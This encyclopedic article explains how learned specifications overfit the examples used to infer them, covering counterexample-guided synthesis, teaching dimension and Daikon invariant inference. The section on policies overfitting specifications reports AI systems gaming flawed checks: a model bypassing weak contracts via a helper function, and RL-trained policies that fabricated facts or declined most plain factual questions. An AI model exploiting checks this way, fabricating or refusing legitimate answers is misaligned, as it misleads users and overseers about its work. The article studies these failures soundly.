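# Overfitting of learned specifications to the examples used to infer them

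## What it means for a learned specification to overfit

A specification separates acceptable behaviour of a program or an AI system from unacceptable behaviour, or ranks behaviours from better to worse. It can be a logical formula, a suite of tests, a list of weighted written criteria (a rubric) or a reward model, which is a learned function that scores behaviour. People rarely write a specification down in full. More often, an engineer or a learning algorithm infers one from examples, such as records of a program running, tests with known results, demonstrations by someone who can do the task, human judgements of which of two responses is better, or earlier failures. The examples are few, and the specification has to cover unseen cases. It can therefore capture incidental features of the examples and miss the intended property, which is what people want the specification to express, whether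 or not anyone has written it down.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every repeated number, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Suppose the user supplies sample lists instead of a description, and none of them contains a repeat. Both programs return every such list unchanged, so adding more of these samples doesn't help distinguish them, but a single sample with a repeat would.

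### How many rules fit the examples

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of specifications or programs it can output. A member of the class is consistent with the examples if it gives the right answer on all of them. A spurious candidate is a consistent member that does not agree with the intended property. The term comes from program synthesis, where *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) measures the potential for overfitting by counting spurious candidates.

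Even in a small case, several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose an online form accepts or rejects codes of one to four letters based only on their length. A rule assigns "accept" or "reject" to each length, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Each example at a new length halves the number of rules that fit, leaving $2^{4-m}$ after $m$ such examples. If the form's designer shows that two letters are wrong and three are right, four rules still fit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove more generally that with $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with observations at $m$ different inputs, and at any unobserved input those functions divide equally among the $k$ answers.

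| Rule | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| Exactly three | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| Any length but two | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| One or three | accept | reject | accept | reject |

Half of the specifications that fit both examples accept a one-letter code and half reject it, and the same is true of a four-letter code. The two examples therefore give no information about those lengths.

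Now suppose the learner can output only threshold rules, which accept every code of at least some minimum length. There are five: minimum lengths of one, two, three and four, and the rule that accepts nothing. Only "three or more" fits the same two examples, and it also classifies codes of the lengths the learner never saw. The examples identify a single rule because their lengths are immediately on either side of the boundary. If the designer had rejected a one-letter code and accepted a four-letter one, three thresholds would still fit.

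All of this gain depends on the intended rule being one of the five. Suppose the form collects airport codes, which have exactly three letters. No threshold rule is right, yet the two examples still single out "three or more", and the learner's output does not show the error. Only an example of length four would reveal it, because no threshold rule would then fit.

The small size of a hypothesis class does not by itself make it a good bet. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using whole numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit, the obvious guess is the one that returns its input unchanged, which belongs to the class of 361 linear functions. But $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ also fits, although it sends 0 to 9 instead of 0, and it belongs to a class of the same size, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$.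 Each class contains exactly one function that fits the three observations. The cubic class is contrived, since its leading terms were derived from those observations, but the counting argument does not distinguish between the two classes, so any reason to prefer the linear one has to come from outside the data. Tom Mitchell had earlier argued that a classifier with no assumptions beyond consistency with its training examples cannot generalize past them, and *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) takes up and strengthens this point.

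According to Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, a learner needs two things besides the examples. It needs a prior, which ranks programs by plausibility before any example arrives, and an input distribution, which defines the inputs on which the learned program has to agree with the intended one. The input distribution is easier to forget. "Three or more" is a good rule for a form whose users only ever type two or three letters.

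### Fitting an accident

Overfitting a specification means choosing a spurious candidate because it fits accidental regularities in the examples. The wording of a rule does not show whether this has happened. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that adds rules to an AI system's instructions, and some of those rules contained specific numbers. A limit taken from a published practice standard would still be correct if every evaluation case were replaced. The same limit might instead have been added because three failing cases happened to exceed it. It could still be right, but three cases give little reason to expect so. Banning specific numbers to prevent overfitting would also exclude the limits that come from a standard.

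Language models do produce spurious candidates when asked to infer rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, states the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that happened to encode each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong output on the new grid. The intended answer to another puzzle was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent values and took the second smallest, which fitted the demonstrations and also got the new grid right. When OpenAI's o3 gave correct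 outputs on grids written as text, about 27% came with a rule that missed the intended concept or failed on the demonstrations. For people the share was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly another 19% of the people's rules. These models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

People can overfit too. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represents the rules that people infer as programs. In 1.7% of the modelled attempts, the program reproduced every training example but predicted a different test output. Some people in the same study picked the rightmost object when the rule was to pick the least common one, which fits two of the three examples. Checking against all the examples exposes that kind of error, but not a spurious candidate, which fits every example.

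### Three kinds of failure

In the most familiar failure, a learned specification fits the examples used to infer it but does noticeably worse on held-out examples of the same kind. This is how machine-learning textbooks describe overfitting, and it is the easiest failure to find because the examples needed to test for it have already been collected.

Held-out examples of the same kind do not reveal misidentification, because the learned specification does well on them and is wrong on behaviour outside them. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approaches from in front of the face. The reward model, trained on comparisons between attempts, learned to use the signed difference between the positions of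 spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. In front of the face, the two rise and fall together, so held-out comparisons do not show which one the model learned. Behind the head, they do not rise and fall together, and the learned reward is higher for moving the spoon there than for feeding the patient. The form for airport codes has the same defect if every test code has two or three letters. In both cases, collecting more examples of the same kind does not help. The examples need better coverage, which is the degree to which they include the kinds of behaviour on which people will later use the specification.

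The flaw can also arise when a person writes the specification by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who does not think of lava when writing a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to identical behaviour wherever there is no lava, so the engineer's tests cannot favour one over the other.

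A misidentified specification can be too strong, meaning it rejects acceptable behaviour, or too weak, meaning it accepts unacceptable behaviour. It can also be both, on different inputs. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses a specification for a method that returns the largest element of an array. The condition on the result was too weak, because it allowed any sufficiently large number. The condition on the input was too strong, because it excluded empty arrays, which the method handles correctly. This exclusion weakens the specification as a whole, because it places no requirement on the result for an empty array. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example of an overly strong specification, a formula about descents in a list. The formula rejects −1, which is the intended output when the list has no descent.

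Much of the literature uses the terms "sound" and "complete", but not always with the same meaning. For Lahiri, a specification is sound if it does not reject valid implementations, so it is not too strong. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, a formula is sound if it admits only intended behaviour, so it is not too weak. The meanings of "complete" are also reversed between the two.

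### Overfitting the examples and overfitting the specification

A specification can overfit the examples used to infer it, which is a separate problem from a program overfitting its specification. In automated program repair, the standard name for the second problem is patch overfitting. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the generation of patches that pass the given tests but are still incorrect. The tests are the specification in this case, and whoever wrote them may have had a clear idea of the intended property but not tested enough of it.

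In AI systems, a policy is usually what overfits the specification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the methods involved. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation; for a language model, these are the possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy through repeated trials to increase its expected reward. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest score. A penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the response distributions of the policy and its starting model, reduces the reward as the policy moves away from that model.

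Optimization changes which of a reward model's errors matter. The model may be accurate on average over the comparisons people collected but score a few unusual responses far too high. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, so they tend to find those responses. Liu and colleagues add that the optimized policy may produce responses that were rare or absent in the original data, for which good held-out accuracy does not guarantee correct scores. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward such responses but does not correct the reward model.

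For this reason, a policy that overfits its specification often exposes the specification's flaws. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model trained to write programs that satisfy formal contracts. One contract constrained the result so little that a program satisfied it without solving the task. Another included a helper function that already computed the required output, which let the model bypass the problem. The formal check worked correctly in both cases, but the contracts were flawed.

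Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show the same thing for learned rewards. They trained two reward models, one starting from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model, on comparisons from the same pool, and matched them at 79.8% held-out accuracy. Then they ran reinforcement learning against each. Policies trained on the Qwen-based scores invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. Policies trained on the Llama-based scores did so in 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before optimization. Fabrication rates were already 83% and 95% before optimization, so the Qwen-based rewards mostly preserved an existing fault, while the Llama-based rewards replaced it with a failure to answer. This difference was not visible in the reward models' held-out accuracy. The experiment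 does not establish that either reward model overfitted its comparisons in the strict sense, since the flaws may also come from the underlying pretrained models.

### Who holds the intended property

Two useful questions about any method of inferring specifications are who holds the intended property and whether the learner can consult them. An oracle is whatever answers a learner's questions. It can be a formal verification tool, a test run, a person or another model.

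In the synthesis problems that Padhi and colleagues study, a logical formula defines correctness from the start. A verifier can check each candidate program against the formula and return a counterexample, an input on which the candidate is wrong. If the formula expresses what people want, spurious candidates take time to check, but the verifier rejects them. Nothing in the synthesis loop can check whether the formula does express what people want. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

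Users who can't write a rule can often still answer a question about a single case. In an example from Chan and Cotterell, someone who wants to reformat a column of names may be unable to write the pattern but can give the right output for any particular name. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm selects the inputs for which the user gives outputs. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, shows the user proposed tests. When the task is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user decides whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder eliminates every candidate program that keeps duplicates.

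Sometimes the learner has only a fixed set of old judgements and nobody to ask. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) derives written principles from preference pairs and finds that twenty pairs are enough in domains where a few principles capture what people prefer. It also warns that demographic or cultural biases in the pairs pass into the specification. The principles would then fit the pairs, and more pairs from the same people would confirm them. Because the specification is text, someone who knows the intended property can at least read it and delete a line, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model.

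## Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop between a learner, which proposes programs that fit the examples collected so far, and an oracle, which looks for an input on which the latest proposal is wrong. In the standard setting, the oracle is a formal verifier that checks each proposal against a complete specification. Overfitting then only slows synthesis, and researchers can measure the delay by counting the extra rounds.

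### The loop

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a logical formula that specifies what the program must do and a grammar that lists the variables, constants and operators the program may contain. The grammar determines the learner's hypothesis class.

In each round, the learner receives a list of examples, initially empty, and returns a program from the grammar that is correct on all of them. The verifier then checks the program against every possible input, usually by using an automated solver to search for an input on which the program violates the formula (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020, *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*). If the solver proves that there is none, the program is correct and the loop stops. Otherwise the solver returns such an input, called a counterexample, which is added to the list. The new example permanently rules out the rejected program and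 every other program that fails on that input.

Take the form for airport codes again. The verifier now holds the full rule, exactly three letters, and the learner can output any of the sixteen rules for lengths one to four. A run might go like this:

| Round | Candidate | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any length | Wrong: one letter should give "reject" |
| 2 | Two or more | Wrong: four letters should give "reject" |
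| 3 | Two or three | Wrong: two letters should give "reject" |
| 4 | Exactly three | Correct |

After the third counterexample, two rules still fit, "exactly three" and the rule that rejects everything. If the learner had chosen the latter, the verifier would have returned a three-letter code and the loop would have run one more round. The examples in this run never single out the right rule on their own, so it takes the verifier's proof to establish which rule is right.

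A verifier also shows when a hypothesis class lacks the intended rule, as the class of threshold rules does here. Once the learner's examples show that four letters are wrong, the only threshold rule that still fits is the one that accepts nothing. The verifier rejects that rule too, so the loop ends without a program.

If the number of candidates is finite, the loop must end, because every round eliminates at least one. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever. The quality of the learner affects how long the loop takes but not whether its result is correct. Polgreen and colleagues used a neural network as the learner, trained on about 29 million random programs. The network's programs were not guaranteed to be correct, but the verifier checked each one, so any program the loop returned satisfied the formula. Feeding counterexamples back to the network nearly doubled the number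 of problems it solved.

### Richer grammars need more rounds

Padhi and colleagues measured the effect of overfitting by varying the grammar. They ran five synthesis tools on 180 problems, most from a 2018 competition, with a 30-minute limit per run. Each tool ran on every problem with six grammars, each of which extends the one before it. Richer grammars let the tools solve some additional problems, but every tool also failed on some problems it had solved with a smaller grammar. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems once the grammar included multiplication by a constant.

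A richer grammar could slow a tool down because it contains more programs to search. To separate this effect from overfitting, the researchers recorded the number of rounds in the tool LoopInvGen and compared successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65% of these comparisons. Among the slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds, 27% took more and 6% took fewer. Most slowdowns therefore came from the larger search, and overfitting probably played a part in about a quarter of them. Of the runs that needed more rounds, 79% also took longer. These figures exclude failed runs, which would have needed an unknown number of rounds, so they may understate the problem.

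One of the competition problems, called fib_19, shows what the extra rounds contain. It concerns this short program:

```
assume 0 ≤ n and 0 ≤ m ≤ n
x = 0;  y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m: y = y + 1
assert y = n
```

The task is to find an invariant of the loop, a statement about the variables that is true every time execution reaches the loop's test. It has to be true at the start, remain true after each pass through the loop, and imply y = n when the loop ends. (If a pass through the loop breaks the candidate, the counterexample is a pair of states instead of a single one, a complication that invariant learners handle with "implication" examples.) LoopInvGen gave these results:

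| Grammar | What it allows | Time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Equations between variables and constants | No solution | – |
| Intervals | Also "greater than" and "less than" | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | Also addition and subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | Also multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | Also multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 68.0 s | 88 |

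With both Polyhedra and Peano, the tool ended at the same invariant:

$$(n \ge y) \wedge (y \ge x) \wedge \big((m = y) \vee (x \ge m \wedge x \ge y)\big)$$

When the loop ends, x is at least n. Since y lies between x and n, it must equal n.

LoopInvGen assembles an invariant from smaller predicates, and the intermediate ones show the overfitting. In round 16 with the Peano grammar, it produced

$$(x \ge n) \vee (x + 1 < n) \vee (2y = n) \vee (y(m-1) = m).$$

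Nothing in the program makes y half of n, so the equation presumably fitted a few of the states collected by then. In the same round with Polyhedra, the predicate began with the same two alternatives but ended with $m \ge x \wedge m = y$, and the equation m = y remains in the final invariant. By round 28 the Peano run was producing terms such as $x^2y > 1$. The final invariant contains only comparisons between variables, so the Intervals grammar can express it too. For this problem, the arithmetic in the larger grammars only increased the number of incorrect predicates that could be learned.

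### Counting the spurious candidates

Padhi and colleagues write Ω for the potential for overfitting, their count of spurious candidates. For a problem S with grammar E and a set Z of input–output examples,

$$\Omega(S, Z) = \big|\{e \in E : e \text{ violates } S \text{ and } e(x) = y \text{ for all } (x,y) \in Z\}\big|.$$

Suppose a form should accept codes of three or more letters, and the learner knows that a two-letter code is invalid and a three-letter code is valid. Then Ω is 3 when all sixteen rules are available and 0 when only the threshold rules are. Enlarging a grammar can never lower Ω for the same specification and examples, because every spurious candidate in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

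They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, a type of result in machine learning showing that no learner is best at everything. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of outputs and m a number smaller than |X|. Suppose the grammar can express more than

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m} \frac{|X|!}{(|X|-i)!}\,|Y|^i$$

different functions. Then for every CEGIS learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m examples, even if the verifier picks the most helpful ones. Some other learner can solve that problem with m examples.

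The sum is the number of possible sequences of at most m counterexamples. A sequence of length i consists of i different inputs in some order, each with one of |Y| outputs. A deterministic learner outputs one function for each sequence, so it can output at most that many functions. If the grammar can express more functions than that, the learner never outputs some of them, and it fails when one of those is the target. A different learner whose first guess is that target solves the same problem immediately.

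For the form, X has four lengths and Y has two answers, so with one counterexample the threshold is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. Any learner given only one counterexample therefore misses at least seven of the sixteen rules. With two counterexamples the threshold rises to 57, which is more than the number of rules, so the theorem no longer applies.

A companion theorem gives a sufficient condition for overfitting. If the grammar expresses more than $\binom{|X|}{m}|Y|^m$ functions, then for some specification every set of $m$ examples leaves at least one spurious candidate. The condition is far from necessary. When $m = 2$, it requires more than 24 functions for the form, but any two examples at different lengths already leave three spurious candidates among the sixteen rules.

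The versions for infinitely many inputs have a more serious limitation. They require a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions, but a grammar whose programs are finite strings over a countable alphabet can express only countably many. For ordinary programs on unbounded integers, the case against rich grammars therefore rests on the experiments and on the result that Ω never falls as the grammar grows.

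In this theory, a synthesized program succeeds only if it satisfies the formula on every input. The usual theory of machine learning instead allows a classifier to be wrong on a small share of inputs and gives probabilistic bounds on that share.

### Searching small grammars first

A smaller grammar has no more spurious candidates than a larger one but may lack the solution, so Padhi and colleagues search several grammars at once. Their first method, PLearn, runs copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution that any copy finds. Every small grammar is part of the full one, so a solution from any copy solves the original problem. As the grammars grew, the number of failures fell and then rose without PLearn, but tended to keep falling with it for all five tools.

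Running six grammars simultaneously takes more computation than running one. Hybrid enumeration achieves a similar effect in a single run. It builds programs from smaller parts, saves the parts for reuse and never constructs the same program twice. It groups programs by grammar and size, estimates the number of programs of size $k$ in a grammar with $c$ components as $c^k$, and tries the smaller groups first. If a small grammar has 10 components and a large one has 20, programs of size two from the large grammar (400) come before programs of size three from the small one (1,000). The search therefore reaches the larger grammar while programs are still short.

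LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration failed less often as the grammar grew, and its median running time stayed within about 4% of the original tool's. With the richest grammar, PLearn used a median of 5.5 times as much total computing time. On the competition problems, hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the competition's winner solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. No entrant had solved the two additional problems.

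### Which counterexamples help

Padhi and colleagues vary the grammar and accept whatever counterexamples the verifier returns. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) studies the oracle instead. It describes a synthesis method by its oracle interface, which specifies the queries the learner may make and the form of the responses. A membership query checks whether a single example is acceptable. A correctness query checks a whole candidate and returns either confirmation or a counterexample. A counterexample query is weaker. It returns a counterexample if the oracle finds one, but finding none does not prove the candidate correct. The guarantee described above requires correctness queries.

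Another type, the distinguishing-input query, helps when checking a candidate against the specification is impractical or impossible. It targets spurious candidates directly. The learner submits its examples and current candidate, and the oracle searches for a second program that fits the same examples, together with an input on which the two programs differ. A membership query for that input then rules out at least one of the two programs.

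For a finite hypothesis class, the number of examples needed has a lower limit called the teaching dimension. Imagine a teacher who knows the target and picks the examples that identify it fastest. The teaching dimension is the number of examples this teacher needs for the hardest target in the class:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

where T(c) contains every sequence of examples that fits c and no other member of C. For the five threshold rules it is two, one example on each side of the boundary. For all sixteen rules it is four. A small class can still be hard to teach. Take the four rules "exactly one letter" to "exactly four letters" and add the rule that rejects everything. To identify this last rule, the teacher has to show a rejection at every length, which takes four examples for a class of five. That is the maximum possible, since the teaching dimension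 never exceeds the size of the class minus one.

Jha and Seshia prove that no oracle returning one example per query can guarantee identifying every target with fewer examples than this. A lucky guess may still end a run sooner, as it did above, when the loop stopped after three counterexamples. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of counterexamples is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Each counterexample eliminates some wrong candidates, and choosing the fewest that eliminate them all is equivalent to the problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible.

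For infinite classes of programs, *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) examines which kinds of counterexample let a learner eventually reach the right program. The smallest counterexample might seem the most informative. In one of the paper's examples, the learner has to find a rectangle on a grid, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). If the verifier always returns the wrong point nearest the centre, it may give (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which lie just outside the four sides. An arbitrary counterexample could be thousands of units away.

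Yet minimal counterexamples do not let a learner solve any additional problems, because the learner can find them itself. If all possible behaviours are numbered and the verifier returns behaviour 900, the learner can test each lower-numbered behaviour that its original candidate allowed. It does this in increasing order, submitting a new candidate that allows only that one behaviour. The behaviour in the first candidate the verifier rejects is the minimal counterexample. This may take hundreds of extra queries, but the learner needs to remember very little.

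Restricting the verifier to history-bounded counterexamples can make a problem unsolvable. Such a verifier returns only counterexamples smaller than some correct example the learner has already seen, much as engineers test a system by slightly altering runs that worked. Suppose the intended program accepts the numbers from 0 to some unknown limit. Every wrongly accepted number is larger than every correct example, so the verifier never returns a counterexample, and a candidate that accepts too many numbers passes every check.

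The same restriction can also help a learner that cannot store its past examples. The learner can recover some of the lost information because the verifier's response depends on the largest correct example so far. It submits candidates already known to be wrong, in increasing size, until the verifier stops rejecting them. This reveals roughly how large the past examples were, and the learner can then test the smaller behaviours one by one. Jha and Seshia construct a family of problems that such a learner can solve only by this method. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need the method, and for it history-bounded counterexamples are strictly worse than arbitrary ones. Counterexamples below a fixed size are strictly worse than arbitrary ones with either kind of memory.

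These results concern what a learner can eventually find. The choice of counterexample does affect how quickly the learner finds it, as Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*. Suppose exactly one of n items is correct and the learner guesses one item at a time. A wrong guess disagrees with the target on two items, the guessed one and the correct one. An adversarial oracle always returns the guessed item, which eliminates only that item, and can force n − 1 guesses. An oracle that picks between the two at random reveals the correct item half the time, so the expected number of guesses is a small constant however large n is.

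This result extends to every oracle that would make the same choice if the candidate and the target were swapped, including oracles that return a random counterexample or the simplest one. With such an oracle, the best learner for a finite hypothesis class needs a number of rounds proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the largest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every sequence of answers matches some hypothesis. The Littlestone dimension is 1 in the example with n items.

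### When the oracle's knowledge is incomplete

Padhi and colleagues exclude programming by example from their theory. The examples are the whole specification in that setting, so every program that fits them counts as correct and Ω is zero by definition, even though the user may have wanted something else. Starting with small grammars still seems to help. They cite work by Inala and Singh, who found that searching successively richer grammars required significantly fewer examples to find programs that generalized well.

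CEGIS can also run against a large but finite dataset. A checker searches the dataset for an example that the candidate program gets wrong, and the loop stops when there are none left to find. The final program is correct on the dataset but is not guaranteed to be correct beyond it. Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2018) examined the counterexamples that such a loop collects in *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*. They call a subset of the data representative if every program that fits the subset also fits the whole dataset. When the task was to reconstruct an ordering of ten items from pairwise comparisons, CEGIS never collected a representative subset, so its final orderings fitted all the data partly by luck. Rerunning the learner on only the counterexamples could produce an ordering that contradicts the rest of the dataset.

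Language models now act as learners in such loops. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could infer a regular expression, a compact pattern describing a set of strings, from examples of strings that do and do not match. The verifier had access to the target pattern and could decide exactly whether a proposal was equivalent to it. On the hardest patterns in one collection, a model given randomly chosen examples succeeded in 3.2% of runs. Counterexamples raised this to 23.8%, and letting the model also reflect on its errors and repair its proposals raised it to 38.1%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7%.

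When the models were not told to prefer simple patterns, they often overfitted early in a run, writing long patterns that fit the few examples they had. Later counterexamples corrected most of this overfitting. Removing the instruction changed the final outcome of only one run in 21 at one level of difficulty and of none at two easier levels. The check was exact, so it detected every failed run.

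Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, used a similar loop with an incomplete check. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote regular expressions from English descriptions, and the checker tested each expression on 24 strings. Concrete counterexamples again helped the model, which solved 27 of 30 tasks within four attempts when it received them and 7 when told only the number of strings it had got wrong. With more attempts, it passed all 24 strings in every task. The researchers call these strings hidden, but the counterexamples came from them, so a perfect score shows only that the model fitted its feedback.

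They then compared each expression with a reference expression on up to 320 further strings, chosen to lie near likely boundaries. The model had up to two chances to repair the errors this exposed. Seven of the 30 expressions were still wrong afterwards. Some accepted an empty string or extra text around the required word, and others allowed too many kinds of character. This study and the one by Liu, Sala and colleagues used different tasks and models, so their success rates are not comparable. Even with the same tasks and models, a pass would mean something different in each study.

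One of the repairs brought the expression closer to the reference but arguably further from the description, which asked for a string that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The expression that passed all 24 strings accepted any string containing "dog". After the extra checks, it accepted only "dog" itself or a single letter, digit or underscore, so it rejects "hotdog", which contains "dog".

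An oracle can also make mistakes. If it wrongly approves a candidate, the loop stops too early, and if it returns a false counterexample, a learner that trusts it discards the right answer. For the airport form, a false report that a three-letter code is invalid would eliminate the correct rule, and no later example would bring it back. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) considers a learner that must rank n items correctly, where each counterexample names a pair in the wrong order. If up to k counterexamples may be false, any learner needs on the order of $n \log n + nk$ queries in the worst case. The same false claim can recur k times, so the learner cannot rely on a claim until it has seen it more than k times. Once k grows faster than log n, guarding against false answers takes more queries than finding the ranking.

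That calculation assumes a limit on the number of false answers. A person or language model acting as judge may instead have a consistent bias and make the same mistake every time a case comes up, so asking again does not expose the mistake. Repair loops for reward models and rubrics often depend on such judges.

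## Inferring program invariants from executions

Counterexample-guided synthesis starts with a formula that defines correct behaviour. Most programs have no such formula, only code and perhaps some tests, so researchers try to recover invariants from the program. One approach is to run the program, record the values of its variables and report what was true in every run. Another is to propose an invariant and have a verifier check it against all possible runs. Both approaches can produce candidates that overfit, but only the verifier is sure to catch them.

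### Invariants that no run contradicts

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a widely used tool that infers invariants from the values it observes as a program runs. Daikon adds code to the program to record its variables' values at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure. It also has a fixed list of templates for possible invariants. A variable may be constant, stay within a range or never be zero. Two variables may always be in the same order, and three may satisfy an equation such as z = ax + by + c.

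Daikon fills in each template with every variable, pair or triple of variables available at a given point, including derived quantities such as the length or sum of an array. It takes the constants from the recorded values. It then tests each candidate on those values one sample at a time and discards it at the first violation. The templates define the hypothesis class, and Daikon keeps every member that fits the runs. A synthesis tool outputs only one consistent candidate, which may happen to be the right one, while Daikon at this step also keeps every spurious candidate.

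Many survivors are coincidences, so Daikon estimates how likely each one would be to appear by chance. Suppose a variable takes values in a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but zero does not occur in s samples. If all r values are equally likely, the probability of this is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^s.$$

If a variable is equally likely to take any of ten values, including zero, the probability that ten samples contain no zero is about 35%, so Daikon does not report that the variable is never zero. After 44 samples without a zero, the probability is below 1%, the limit used in the paper's experiments, and Daikon reports the invariant. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower limit for actual use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1% may report thousands of coincidences.

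This calculation does not protect against unrepresentative tests. Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the N elements of an array. The tests were 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. Daikon found the intended property, that the result equals the sum of the array. It also found that N equals the array's length, a necessary condition that the textbook had left out. But it reported that N is between 7 and 13, although the textbook requires only that N is not negative. This range passed the statistical test because the test suite really was limited to arrays of those lengths. An array of 3 elements would falsify the lower limit, and an array of 14 would falsify the upper one.

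More arrays of the same kind make the problem worse. The first 100 arrays supported only one limit on the elements, a minimum of −100, while larger suites always produced an upper limit too. This is misidentification, since held-out arrays from the same generator would also satisfy the false limits. When the researchers drew lengths and elements from exponential distributions with the same averages, the invariants specific to the first suite disappeared, and the output almost matched the textbook's specification.

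### Better tests and human review

A test suite that is good at finding bugs is not necessarily good for inferring invariants. Ernst (2000) points out in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* that a suite designed to execute each statement as few times as possible would be efficient but a poor basis for generalizing.

Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, measured the effect of the tests on a financial transaction system of about 1,500 lines. They wrote the system, its tests and a specification themselves, ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests and compared the results with the specification. In four of the runs, recall is the share of the specification's properties that Daikon found, and precision is the share of its reported invariants that were correct:

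| Tests | Branches covered | Correct | Incorrect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, invalid requests | 7.2% | 188 | 517 | 20.5% | 26.7% |
| Unit tests, valid requests | 11.4% | 448 | 982 | 48.9% | 31.3% |
| Integration tests, valid requests | 61.4% | 854 | 2,028 | 93.1% | 29.6% |
| All tests | 90.4% | 898 | 2,340 | 97.9% | 27.7% |

Higher test coverage led Daikon to find more correct invariants, but the number of incorrect ones rose just as fast. Some of the errors arose because the tests used fixed values. For example, Daikon inferred that the amount of a transaction is always 50, 100 or 200. It did not report in any of the nine runs that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited, although its templates can express this. Chircop and colleagues recommend more varied inputs and more repetitions of each behaviour. They tested only one system and used a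 demanding standard, counting an invariant as incorrect if it was stricter or looser than the intended property.

Someone then has to remove the incorrect invariants. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) asked 30 students in South Korea to sort Daikon's invariants for three small Java classes into correct and incorrect. Between 65% and 83% of the invariants were correct, as far as the researchers could tell from heavy random testing and manual inspection. On average, the students misclassified 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group of students.

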